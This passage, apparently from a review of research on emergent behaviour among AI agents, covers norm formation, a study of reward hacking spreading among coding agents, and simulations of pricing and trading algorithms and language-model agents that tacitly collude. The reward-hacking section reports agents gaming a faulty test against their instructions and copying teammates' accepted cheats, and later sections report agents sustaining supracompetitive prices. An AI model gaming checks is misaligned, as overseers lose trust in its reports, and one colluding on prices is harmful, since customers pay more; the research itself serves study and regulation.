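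Measuring the norm also strengthened it, because later prompts reminded agents of their answers. The prompts also assigned each agent a tendency to cooperate. The designer's choices therefore did much to shape the norm, even though nobody told the agents what to contribute.

Muralidharan and colleagues then replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers that thought half the usual contribution was enough. When they did this after 20 rounds, the difference between the newcomers and the rest nearly vanished within five rounds. When they did it after only 10 rounds, some of the difference remained. Older norms may therefore be harder to change, which is a reason to act early against a harmful one. However, these newcomers could adapt, unlike a committed minority.

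### How cheating spreads despite a written rule

Agents in these games were free to choose any action. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies how reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, spreads among agents whose instructions forbid it. The 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

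Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests. One test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited tailoring the program to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could cheat, for example, by making the program return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

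Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. This is weak evidence about enforced rules, however, because the penalty was only a line of text and the agents had no earnings to lose.

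Cheating also spread without any sign that agents accepted it. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheating agent in each. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours. After three rounds, 30 per cent of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent where honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of agents without one.

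The timing of a warning affected how often agents cheated. In one experiment with teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if the record already showed it as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before any work is accepted.

Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 per cent of the rest. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

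It is debatable how far this is a norm. A cheat passes the test whatever the other agents do, so cheating is not a convention. Vaid suggests that agents take a cheat's acceptance as permission, but also that they see in the record a method that works after every honest attempt has failed. It seems to matter less that the cheat came from a teammate. All 84 agents in one condition copied a teammate's accepted cheat, but 72 of 84 also copied a cheat that appeared in the record as their own earlier work.

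The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other models from the same company may behave differently. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Both emergence and the designed check failed in these experiments. The check rewarded cheating, and only an instruction discouraged it. A firm would create a similar conflict if it told its pricing agent to obey competition law but judged the agent only by profit.

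### Agents without a set payoff

These experiments do not support relying on emergent norms as a safeguard, because groups of agents also settled on biased choices and spread forbidden ones. It is less clear how often deployed agents would do the same. Anagnou and Salge argue that the results of the naming and donor games largely follow from the payoffs, because the researchers told agents what to maximise. Deployed agents often have no explicit score. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent that is told to "get a good deal" but also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent. Which aim prevails depends on the agent's instructions and training, and a payoff table cannot predict the norms that many such agents would form.

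Some experiments without payoffs suggest what training contributes. Zhu and colleagues showed models a simulated group whose members all gave the same wrong answer to a question. Models that had answered correctly on their own switched to the majority's answer in many cases. The other group members were lines of text that could not respond, so the experiment shows a tendency from which norms could grow, rather than a norm. Bito and colleagues used questions with no correct answer and found that conformity rose when the vote was public, when it would count in a performance review, or when the model would keep working with the same colleagues. Five of the six models showed this social conformity.

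Deployed agents will also often interact with agents built on other companies' models, whereas nearly all the populations in these experiments consisted of copies of one model. Copies share biases, which may make it easier for them to agree.

Anagnou and Salge propose studying deployed systems by reconstructing them from their logs and replaying them without the channels through which agents reward or punish each other. If a pattern of behaviour disappears in the replay, the agents were actively maintaining it. For pricing agents, this could help distinguish high prices that depend on retaliation from those caused by poor learning, but an investigator would need access to all the sellers' software.

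## Simulations of pricing and trading algorithms that learn by trial and error

Researchers who simulate sellers run all the software themselves, so they can read off what each program would do in any situation. They can also force one program to cut its price and watch how the other reacts. Calvano and colleagues did both in 2020 with Q-learning programs in the standard duopoly. Much of the later research on algorithmic collusion extends or disputes their experiment.

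### How a Q-learner sets prices in the duopoly

Each program chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 (slightly below the competitive price) to 1.97 (slightly above the monopoly price). Its state is the pair of prices from the last period, which is all it remembers. There are 15 × 15 = 225 states with 15 possible prices in each, so the program's table has 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the discounted profit from charging that price in that state and then charging the prices with the highest estimates in later periods.

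Suppose both programs charged 1.78 in the last period, and one now tries 1.66 while the other stays put. Per hundred potential customers, the first program earns 35.2 instead of 32.3. The next state is the pair 1.66 and 1.78. Say that the highest value in the table for that state is only 600, because the rival tends to respond with a low price, and that the cell for the price cut currently holds 640. With a discount factor of 0.95, the new estimate is

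35.2 + 0.95 × 600 = 605.2

With a learning rate of 0.15, the program moves the cell 15 per cent of the way there:

0.85 × 640 + 0.15 × 605.2 ≈ 634.8

The cut raised this period's profit, but the program's estimate of the cut's value fell, so the program now has less reason to cut again. By comparison, if both programs charged 1.78 forever, each would earn a discounted total of 32.3 / (1 − 0.95) = 646. The program was not given any information about retaliation, and its table reflects retaliation only through the lower profits that followed earlier cuts.

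To fill in the table, the program also has to try prices that look bad. In period t it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt). In the runs Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, β was 4 in a million, so the program chose at random about 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods, 14 per cent after 500,000 and 2 per cent after a million. It visited each cell about 20 times through random choices alone.

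### What the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of 100 learning rates and 100 speeds at which exploration faded. A session ended when both programs' preferred prices in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached this point, taking between 400,000 and several million periods.

The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on the settings, and 85 per cent in the runs examined most closely. If both sellers charged the same price, a gain of 85 per cent would correspond to a price of about 1.77, roughly two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The two programs ended up charging the same constant price in only 28 per cent of sessions. In the others, they settled on two different prices or on a repeating cycle. In about half of all sessions, each program's strategy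 was a best response to the other's. Programs whose strategy was not a best response lost very little profit as a result.

High prices mostly disappeared when the programs could not sustain them by punishment. Programs without memory earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid would explain. With a discount factor of 0.35, just below the level at which a trigger strategy can sustain high prices in this market, the profit gain was 16 per cent.

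The forced price cut provides more direct evidence. When both programs had settled at 1.78 and the researchers made one of them charge less for a single period, the other lowered its price in the next period by about 13 per cent, to around 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. The program that had cut its price also charged a low price in that period, on average just above its rival's. The punishment usually ended after five to seven periods. A cut from 1.78 reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent, and across all sessions more than 95 per cent of such cuts were unprofitable.

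No pair of programs learned the trigger strategy from the theory, in which one price cut ends the high price permanently. Calvano and colleagues explain that a program that explores will eventually cut its price by accident, so a convention must survive such accidents to last. After small forced cuts, both prices dropped below the level of the cut before recovering, which would not be expected if they were simply drifting back to their resting point.

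*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) found a similar pattern in a simpler market, where the most successful Q-learners adopted "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating an action after a good payoff and changing it after a bad one. Suppose two agents use this strategy in Shoham and Tennenholtz's cooperation game, and one defects. It earns 3 and keeps defecting, while its partner gets −3 and switches to defection. Both then get −2 and return to cooperation. The first defector earns a total of 1 over these two rounds, compared with 2 if both had cooperated.

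The profit gain fell as Calvano and colleagues added sellers, but only to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. In early experiments with people, tacit collusion was rare among three sellers and almost unknown among four. Unequal costs also did little to prevent collusion among the algorithms. The gain was still 76 per cent when one seller's costs were half the other's. A seller that entered and left the market at random disrupted collusion most, reducing the gain to below 60 per cent and making many price cuts profitable.

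### Whether training takes too long to matter

At moderate settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if sellers changed their prices every five minutes. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, object that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, a firm values profit a hundred periods ahead at less than 1 per cent of the same profit today, so it would gain practically nothing from a high price that arrives hundreds of thousands of periods later.

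Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before training ends, and that firms could train their programs offline. They tested how far offline training carries over by pairing each trained program with a new rival. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, so most of what a program had learned was a convention with its original rival. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to its original level.

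Algorithms that learn faster weaken the objection further. Q-learning updates one table cell at a time, while a neural network can apply what it learns about one price to similar prices. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), sellers that learned with neural networks began to raise prices as soon as the set-up let them, unlike Q-learners, although the method worked only in some runs. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports Frick's result that such methods can reach supracompetitive prices after much shorter training.

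The objection is therefore strong against Q-learning but weaker against the algorithms a firm might install today. Little is known about which ones firms actually use. According to the consultancy magazine ThinkSet, there is no evidence that anyone uses the algorithm from the 2020 experiment in a real market.

### Collusion by mistake

Some learners charge high prices because they have not discovered that a lower price would be more profitable. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call this "seeming collusion". They simulated battery operators and traced the high profits to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy.

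In the cooperation game, two learners without memory cannot punish anyone, but they can still end up cooperating, much as HCR agents do, if both stop defecting at about the same time. Either learner would then earn 3 by defecting once more. But if exploration has already faded, neither tries it, and their tables keep the low estimate for defection that they learned when both were defecting.

Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov analysed learners of this kind in *Collusion by mistake* (2024). Learners that keep exploring at a constant rate for ever do not learn to cooperate, while those whose exploration fades too fast may never learn to compete. In simulations of a Cournot market, where the learners did have a one-period memory, cooperation fell as the final exploration rate rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

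This seems to contradict the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which programs tended to earn most when they explored extensively, but the two experiments varied different things. In the 2020 experiment, exploration eventually faded away, however slowly, whereas a program that still picks one price in ten at random keeps disturbing what its rival has learned. The memoryless programs in the 2020 experiment explored widely and priced almost competitively, as the theory of mistakes predicts. Mistakes are therefore a good explanation for high prices among programs that explore little, but a poor one for the main result of the 2020 experiment.

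*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) describes work by Banchio, Skrzypacz and Mantegazza in which Q-learners too simple to learn punishment still reached high prices because of statistical errors. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai studied sellers that run price experiments and ignore their rivals. Prices ended up competitive when the experiments were noisy, but above the competitive level when the results were clear.

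Whether the punishments show collusion is also open to doubt. ThinkSet reports that Epivent and Lambin found price wars among Q-learners after a rival raised its price as well as after a cut, though a colluding seller would have no reason to punish a rise. Calvano and colleagues had already noticed that their programs punished any move away from the usual pair of prices. This makes the programs look less like deliberate cartel members, but prices stay high because undercutting is still unprofitable. The neural-network sellers in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* behaved more as the theory predicts. They lowered their prices after a rival's cut and generally raised them after a rival's rise.

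High prices that depend on mistakes are also less stable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that "naive" collusion, which involves no punishment, is not a Nash equilibrium unless the high price is an equilibrium of the one-period game.

### Whether the sellers need the same software

In the main experiments, both sellers run the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment. Den Boer and colleagues found that this algorithm loses to the first alternative pricing rule they tried against it, so a firm would have no reason to keep using it. They also suggest that sellers would need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise this closely.

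The starting values in the table also matter. Calvano and colleagues tried several, and the profit gain stayed well above 70 per cent. But when *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) dropped a common assumption about how researchers initialise their agents, equilibria in which every seller earned supracompetitive profits became hard to find. Sellers could still reach such an equilibrium by using the same pretrained algorithm from a third party or by agreeing on their settings. In a brief, the US Federal Trade Commission argues that existing law covers both practices.

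Abada and colleagues let managers choose their software. An actor-critic program, which uses one neural network to choose actions and another to evaluate them, consistently earned more than Q-learning. When sellers used more advanced programs, the apparent collusion disappeared. A manager who deliberately picks a less advanced program might be tacitly colluding, since the choice makes sense only if the rival does the same.

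The sellers in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* also used an advanced method, and some of them learned to keep prices high, so better software does not always lead to competition. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* summarises simulations by Schlechtinger and colleagues in which the outcome depended on both the algorithm and the market. Simulations like these show that high prices can emerge without anyone designing them, sometimes backed by real punishments. They do not show how often this would happen among firms that choose their own software and replace it when it performs badly.

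### Traders with private information

The time objection is weakest in financial markets. Calvano and colleagues note that millions of interactions could take place there within days or even hours, although their model does not fit such markets in its current form.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) extends a classic model by the economist Albert Kyle. In each period, a few speculators learn what an asset is really worth and decide how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders unrelated to the asset's value. Many "information-insensitive" investors buy more when the price is lower. A market maker, who cannot tell the orders apart, then sets a price that balances the cost of holding the asset against the risk of mispricing it.

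The speculators face much the same problem as firms in Cournot competition, because every extra unit they buy pushes the price towards the asset's true value and shrinks the profit on all their other units. Suppose that an asset priced at 100 is worth 110, that two speculators know this, and that each unit they buy raises the price by 1. In the Nash equilibrium, each buys 3.33 units, the price rises to 106.67 and each earns 11.1. If each bought only 2.5 units, each would earn 12.5, but the price would stop at 105, leaving it 5 below the true value instead of 3.33.

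In simulations by Dou and colleagues, informed speculators that ran Q-learning came to trade less aggressively, and earn more, than they would have under competition. This collusion made the market less liquid and prices less informative.

### Two routes to the same restraint

A speculator that expects its rival to buy 2.5 units would do best to buy 3.75. It would then earn 14.1, instead of the 12.5 it would earn by also buying 2.5. Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms that keep it from buying more.

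One is a price-trigger strategy. The speculators cannot see each other's orders, but they remember the last price and the asset's last value. If the price strays too far from the level expected when everyone holds back, they trade aggressively for a while, and all of them earn less. In the example, an order of 3.75 units raises the price by an extra 1.25. This stands out if noise traders typically move the price by 0.5, but not if they move it by 5.

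Dou and colleagues prove that speculators with correct expectations cannot sustain collusion in this way when there is a lot of noise or when price efficiency is high, meaning the price stays close to the asset's expected value. With a lot of noise, prices are not informative enough to reveal cheating, and with high price efficiency, trades move the price so much that they leave too little profit to be worth protecting.

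In the other markets, the Q-learners still earned excess profits because of a bias in how they learn. Noise makes large orders riskier than small ones. If noise traders push the price up by another 5, a speculator that bought 3.75 units loses 4.7, while one that bought 2.5 breaks even. After a few such losses, the table shows a low value for the large order and the program stops placing it, so it rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. A lucky streak doesn't have the same lasting effect, because the program keeps placing the order until the estimate comes down. Over time, the programs discard aggressive strategies that would have earned more.

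Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The second resembles Abada and colleagues' collusion by mistake, except that profits hardly depend on the exploration rate. They depend mainly on the forgetting rate, which is how quickly new results displace old ones in the table.

The two mechanisms respond to market conditions in different ways:

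| | Price-trigger strategy | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the simulations produced it** | Little noise and low price efficiency | Much noise or high price efficiency |
| **Effect of less noise** | More collusion | Less collusion |
| **Effect of more patient traders** | More collusion | Little change |
| **Whom the speculators mainly profit from** | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |

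All the speculators ran the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say that this helps both mechanisms but is not strictly necessary. They also think it is realistic, because trading firms often build on similar models. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes more broadly that a market that works well with random traders may not do so with traders that make the same errors.

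Dou and colleagues add that no speculator would want to upgrade its software, because the others would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. This assumes that firms anticipate their rivals' response. Abada and colleagues found instead that a seller gains by upgrading alone. Choosing software is then another cooperation game, and firms may or may not settle on the crude option.

Market makers, like speculators, can learn such restraint. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites simulations by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers learned to keep the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices, above the competitive level.

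### Whether this is just how markets work

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) counted 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in the 44-page paper by Dou and colleagues, although they deny any agreement, communication or intent in their abstract. Brown asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent.

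This is fair as a point about everyday language, and it carries some weight in law. But economists have long used "tacit collusion" for restraint without agreement, and a different word would not change who loses money. Informed traders do normally hold back. In the example, two competing speculators already buy less than they would if their orders did not move the price. Dou and colleagues use the profit earned with that ordinary caution as their benchmark and count only the profit above it.

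Brown's objection is stronger against the learning bias than against the price-trigger strategy. Traders that become too cautious after a run of losses are not obviously doing anything wrong, even though their caution costs other investors money. Under the price-trigger strategy, by contrast, traders punish each other for deviating, which would not happen in a competitive market.

### Why the two routes need different rules

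A regulator could forbid trading programs to retaliate, for instance by barring them from trading more aggressively after a rival appears to stop colluding. This would remove the threat behind a price-trigger strategy, but it would not prevent collusion caused by the learning bias, because programs that collude that way do not retaliate.

A rule against the bias has to change how the programs learn. Abada and Lambin found that a regulator may be able to improve outcomes by intervening while programs learn. But they were addressing imperfect exploration, and forcing programs to explore more would achieve little in the trading model. Limiting the forgetting rate or requiring competing firms to use different algorithms would be more useful there.

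Some remedies for one mechanism could strengthen the other. Less noise would weaken the bias, but it would also make cheating easier to detect, which would help speculators that use price triggers. Slower forgetting has the same drawback. Dou and colleagues found that programs that explore more need to forget more slowly to earn high profits from price-trigger strategies. In a quiet market, limiting how fast programs forget could therefore replace collusion through biased learning with collusion through price triggers.

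The regulator would first have to identify the mechanism at work. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies and courts could subpoena pricing algorithms and test them in a simulated copy of the market, which nobody can do with human managers. Forcing one program to deviate from its usual pricing would then show whether the others retaliate. As with the replays that Anagnou and Salge propose, the agency would need every seller's program, because a program paired with an unfamiliar rival soon behaves differently.

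An audit based on regret would not need to identify the mechanism. In the example, a speculator that always buys 2.5 units would have earned about 1.6 more per period by buying 3.75, if its rival's orders had stayed the same. This holds whether the threat of retaliation or a bad estimate kept its orders small. To calculate the figure, though, the auditor would need to know what information the speculator had about the asset's value at the time and how far a larger order would have moved the price.

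## Experiments with language models that set prices

Q-learning programs take too long to train for a firm that wants results quickly, but a language model can start setting prices at once. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have recently adopted generative AI for pricing.

### Two prompts in the standard duopoly

Fish and colleagues put two agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 into the standard duopoly for 300 periods. In each period, an agent's prompt gave its goal, its cost per unit, a price above which nobody would buy, and up to 100 periods of history with both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. The model retains nothing between calls, so each agent also kept two short files of plans and insights, which it rewrote every period and received in the next prompt. The agents could not message each other.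 The prompt omitted the demand formula and the fact that the rival was a program.

The researchers picked GPT-4 because it could price well on its own. In all three test runs without a rival, it came close to the most profitable price within 100 periods. GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1, Claude Instant and Llama 2 never settled near that price, so if they charged high prices against a rival, the cause might be incompetence rather than collusion.

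Fish and colleagues then compared two prompts, running each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies. The "profit prompt" added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The "undercutting prompt" allowed risky or aggressive experiments and said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

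Prices ended up above the competitive level under both prompts. They averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods with the undercutting prompt, or 0.48 on the collusion index. With the profit prompt they were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the two sellers' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. The reminder about undercutting lowered prices without telling the agents anything new. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether pricing below the competitor typically sells more, agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20.

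The results also held when demand varied at random and when one seller had a better product. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt runs with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, at a high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79, or 0.70 on the index, and the median was 1.72. With DeepSeek-V3.1, Garra found the same difference between the prompts, but prices were much closer to the competitive level.

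Fish and colleagues also rewrote the undercutting prompt to say that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. Over 12 runs, the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. That instruction is as consistent with a discount factor of 0.9 as with one of 0.1, and any factor above 0.39 can sustain the monopoly price, so the theory gives little reason to expect a larger change. But the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model write more about it.

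The wording of the prompt also affected bidding in auctions. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, and the higher bidder paid its own bid. The agents' average profit was 11.5 per cent of the item's value when the prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6 per cent when it included a reminder that higher bids win more often.

### Whether worry about price wars keeps prices high

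Researchers can test why the agents keep prices up by rewriting the agents' files. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war, nearly all about avoiding one. They chose three, including "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". They then went back to periods 2 to 13 of all 42 runs, replaced an agent's plans with one of these sentences, erased its insights and let it choose its price again.

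Over 3,024 trials of this "implantation" method, the new prices were on average 0.039 higher than the original ones, about 9 per cent of the distance between the competitive and the monopoly price. The effect was 0.058 with the undercutting prompt and 0.020 with the profit prompt, perhaps because agents with the profit prompt were already avoiding price wars.

Fish and colleagues also erased the insights in a second set of trials, in which they implanted sentences about undercutting, and prices fell by 0.038. Because they erased the insights in both sets, erasure cannot explain the difference in prices between them, which must come from the implanted sentences. The written worry therefore affects the price, although each trial measured only a single decision early in a run.

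An agent might worry about retaliation that never comes. To see how the agents really responded to each other, Fish and colleagues ran a regression on periods 101 to 300. For the profit prompt, it gives

next price = constant + 0.48 × own last price + 0.10 × rival's last price

With the undercutting prompt, the two coefficients are 0.28 and 0.02. Fish and colleagues interpret the positive coefficients as a scheme of rewards and punishments that fade over several periods. They note that the scheme is steeper under the prompt with the higher prices.

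However, the punishments look too small to deter undercutting. Suppose that both sellers charge 1.925 and one cuts its price to 1.66 for a single period. It gains 7.4 per hundred potential customers. According to the regression, the other seller lowers its next price by only 0.03 and its later prices by progressively less, which costs the first seller about 2.6 in total, so the cut is still profitable. The regression averages over everyday price changes, so the agents may react more strongly to a large cut. Forcing one agent to undercut, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learners, would be a more direct test. So far, there is better evidence that these agents avoid undercutting because they expect a price war than that they would start one if undercut.

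### What the agents see and how they answer

A market in which the cheapest seller takes every customer is a harder test, because the slightest undercut doubles a seller's sales. Bichler and colleagues used such a market, with 1,000 customers who each pay up to 0.36 for a product that costs 0.10 to make. Sellers choose from 21 evenly spaced prices, and when there are two sellers, only the lowest three prices (0.100, 0.113 and 0.126) are competitive.

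The first experiment paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, with ten runs of ten million periods for each of the 28 pairs. In 25 pairs, prices ended up competitive, which fits the theorems about regret. The other three pairs all involved UCB or PPO. UCB estimates the most profit each price might plausibly earn and picks the price with the highest estimate, so it favours prices it has rarely tried. When two copies of UCB competed, prices stayed at 0.93 on a scale from cost (0) to the ceiling (1). The copies may have tried the same prices at the same time, so that neither found out what undercutting would earn. PPO trains a neural network to maximise total reward. Prices reached 0.25 when it faced UCB, and 0.46 when it faced an algorithm that picks the best reply to a weighted average of the rival's past prices.

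Bichler and colleagues then let language models, mainly Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play against copies of themselves in two set-ups:

| | Point-price agents | Distribution agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer** | One price, every period | A probability for each of the 21 prices, every 25 or 50 periods |
| **History** | Raw list of the last 100 periods | Summary of sales and profits at each price |
| **Rival's prices** | Visible | Hidden |
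| **Customers' share of the gains from trade** | 15% | 95% |

The gains from trade are 0.26 per customer, so a 15 per cent share corresponds to an average price of about 0.32 and a 95 per cent share to about 0.11. The same model in the same market set prices near the monopoly level in one set-up and near cost in the other.

To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed the point-price set-up one feature at a time in the standard duopoly, with five runs for each version. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agents had to choose from a grid or answer with probabilities. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the collusion index, as did replacing the raw history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further, and the whole distribution set-up, including the long gaps between decisions, lowered it to 0.13. The form of the answer made little difference by itself,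 though it may have some effect when the agents have less information. Results varied widely between runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

The agents' notes changed with the information they were given. When the agents saw raw histories and rival prices, 96 to 99 per cent of their notes dealt with the opponent, for example with how to avoid a price war, whichever way they answered. When they saw summaries instead, with rival prices hidden, 3 to 6 per cent did, and most of the rest were about which prices had sold well. An agent that sees only its own results seems to treat pricing as a search problem, and in a market like this one the search leads to lower prices.

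Sellers might adopt language models even if the models never raised prices. Over 2,000 periods, distribution agents earned 71 to 72 per cent of the joint profit against each of four standard learners, mostly by undercutting the learners while they were still exploring. Faster learners did better, and one that used the rival's visible price to work out what every other price would have earned took 71 per cent of the profit against a point-price agent.

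Prices can also rise very quickly. In one run, a point-price agent faced a simple rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it after a period without one. From period 3, the agent matched the rule's price. Every tie counted as a sale, so the rule kept raising its price, and both prices reached the ceiling in period 21.

### One seller holds the price and another undercuts it

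Sellers with different set-ups often followed a pattern that Bichler and colleagues call anchor-and-harvest. One agent keeps or restores a high price, the anchor, and the other sells just below it. In one run, a point-price agent played a distribution agent that could see its prices and decided every period. In the last 100 periods, the point-price agent always charged the maximum price of 0.36. The distribution agent charged the same price in about two-thirds of those periods and one step less in the rest.

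When the two prices match, each seller earns 130. When the distribution agent undercuts, it earns 247 and the anchor earns nothing. The distribution agent averages about 169 per period, against 87 for the anchor. But if the anchor gave up and both charged 0.126, the highest competitive price, each would earn only 13. The anchor therefore has good reason to tolerate some undercutting, and customers pay almost the monopoly price throughout.

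When the distribution agent could not see its rival's prices, it inferred from its own sales that high prices still worked and followed the anchor up and down. Prices moved in cycles and averaged 0.26 instead of 0.36, so hiding prices helped customers, but far less than when both sellers were distribution agents. The distribution agent still took 71 per cent of the profit.

Adding sellers did not reliably lower prices. Three-seller markets that mixed the two types ended at or near the competitive level, but three point-price agents averaged 0.26, and four settled at the ceiling from period 74. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these mixed and larger markets only once, so the results show that these outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

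Fish and colleagues gave one GPT-4 agent the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, and saw a milder version of the same split. Both prices stayed above the competitive level, but the agent with the profit prompt charged more and earned less than the other.

### Whether collusion survives differences between sellers

Keppo and colleagues argue that collusion among language models is fragile, because in most of the earlier experiments the sellers were nearly identical. They ran the standard duopoly with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, and varied one thing at a time. A run ended when the prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. Each prompt stated a discount factor, 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for an impatient one. There were ten runs of each pairing:

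| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| **Two patient models** | 1.80 | 22% |
| **Two impatient models** | 1.47 | 0% |
| **One patient, one impatient** | 1.62 | 10% |
| **One sees rival prices, one does not** | 1.58 | 7% |
| **32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models** | 1.78 | 21% |
| **Model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning** | 1.51 | 2% |
| **Model and a Q-learner that still learns** | 1.58 | 8% |

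An explicit discount factor of 0 made the sellers compete, which the vaguer instruction in Fish and colleagues' experiment had not done. Giving the sellers different levels of patience more than halved the price rise but did not eliminate it. In theory, the rise should have disappeared, because a trigger strategy fails if either seller is too impatient.

For unequal data, Keppo and colleagues extend the trigger-strategy model by assuming that the rival detects an undercut only with probability ρ. In the notation used earlier, where D is the profit from undercutting, M the monopoly profit and N the competitive profit, a seller keeps to the high price if

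δ ≥ (D − M) / (D − M + ρ(M − N))

If the rival always notices an undercut, the threshold discount factor for the monopoly price in the duopoly is the familiar 0.39. If it notices half the time, the threshold rises to 0.56. This rise is consistent with the low prices in the experiment but too small to explain them. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 would be deterred even if its rival noticed only one undercut in 29, and a rival can usually notice from its own sales. The prices are more likely low because an agent that cannot see the other's prices has trouble finding the high price in the first place, as Bichler and colleagues' experiments suggest.

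The pairings with Q-learners are weak evidence that different kinds of software compete, because 1,000 periods may have been too few for a Q-learner to adapt to its new rival. The pairing of a large and a small model is evidence against this. It took more than twice as long to settle, but the larger model then held the price, the smaller one followed, and the price was almost as high as between equal models.

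Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion breaks up as sellers are added, with prices 36 per cent above the competitive level for three sellers, 11 per cent for four and 3 per cent for five. These percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. The table uses the benchmarks for each number of sellers instead:

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Collusion index |
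|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.72 |
| **3** | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| **4** | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| **5** | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

With three sellers, prices were exactly at the monopoly level. With five, prices were still about 15 per cent above the competitive level for five sellers after 1,000 periods, although they had not settled. Adding sellers weakens the collusion, but much less than the original percentages suggest.

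### Markets that mix models from different companies

*Who Leads and Who Collects* tests model variety more directly, with four sellers and the cheapest current models from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each of 11 model combinations ran 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The prompt was a shortened version of the profit prompt, with no mention of undercutting.

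When all four sellers used the same model, the average profit gain was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. It was −0.15 for GPT because prices averaged 2.62, far above the monopoly price, and not because the sellers competed. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, prices stayed fixed at 3.00 and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, while the agents described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

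The mixed markets did not simply fall between the unmixed ones:

| Market | Profit gain | Average of the same models unmixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| **Two Gemini, two DeepSeek** | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| **Two Claude, two DeepSeek** | 0.33 | 0.52 |
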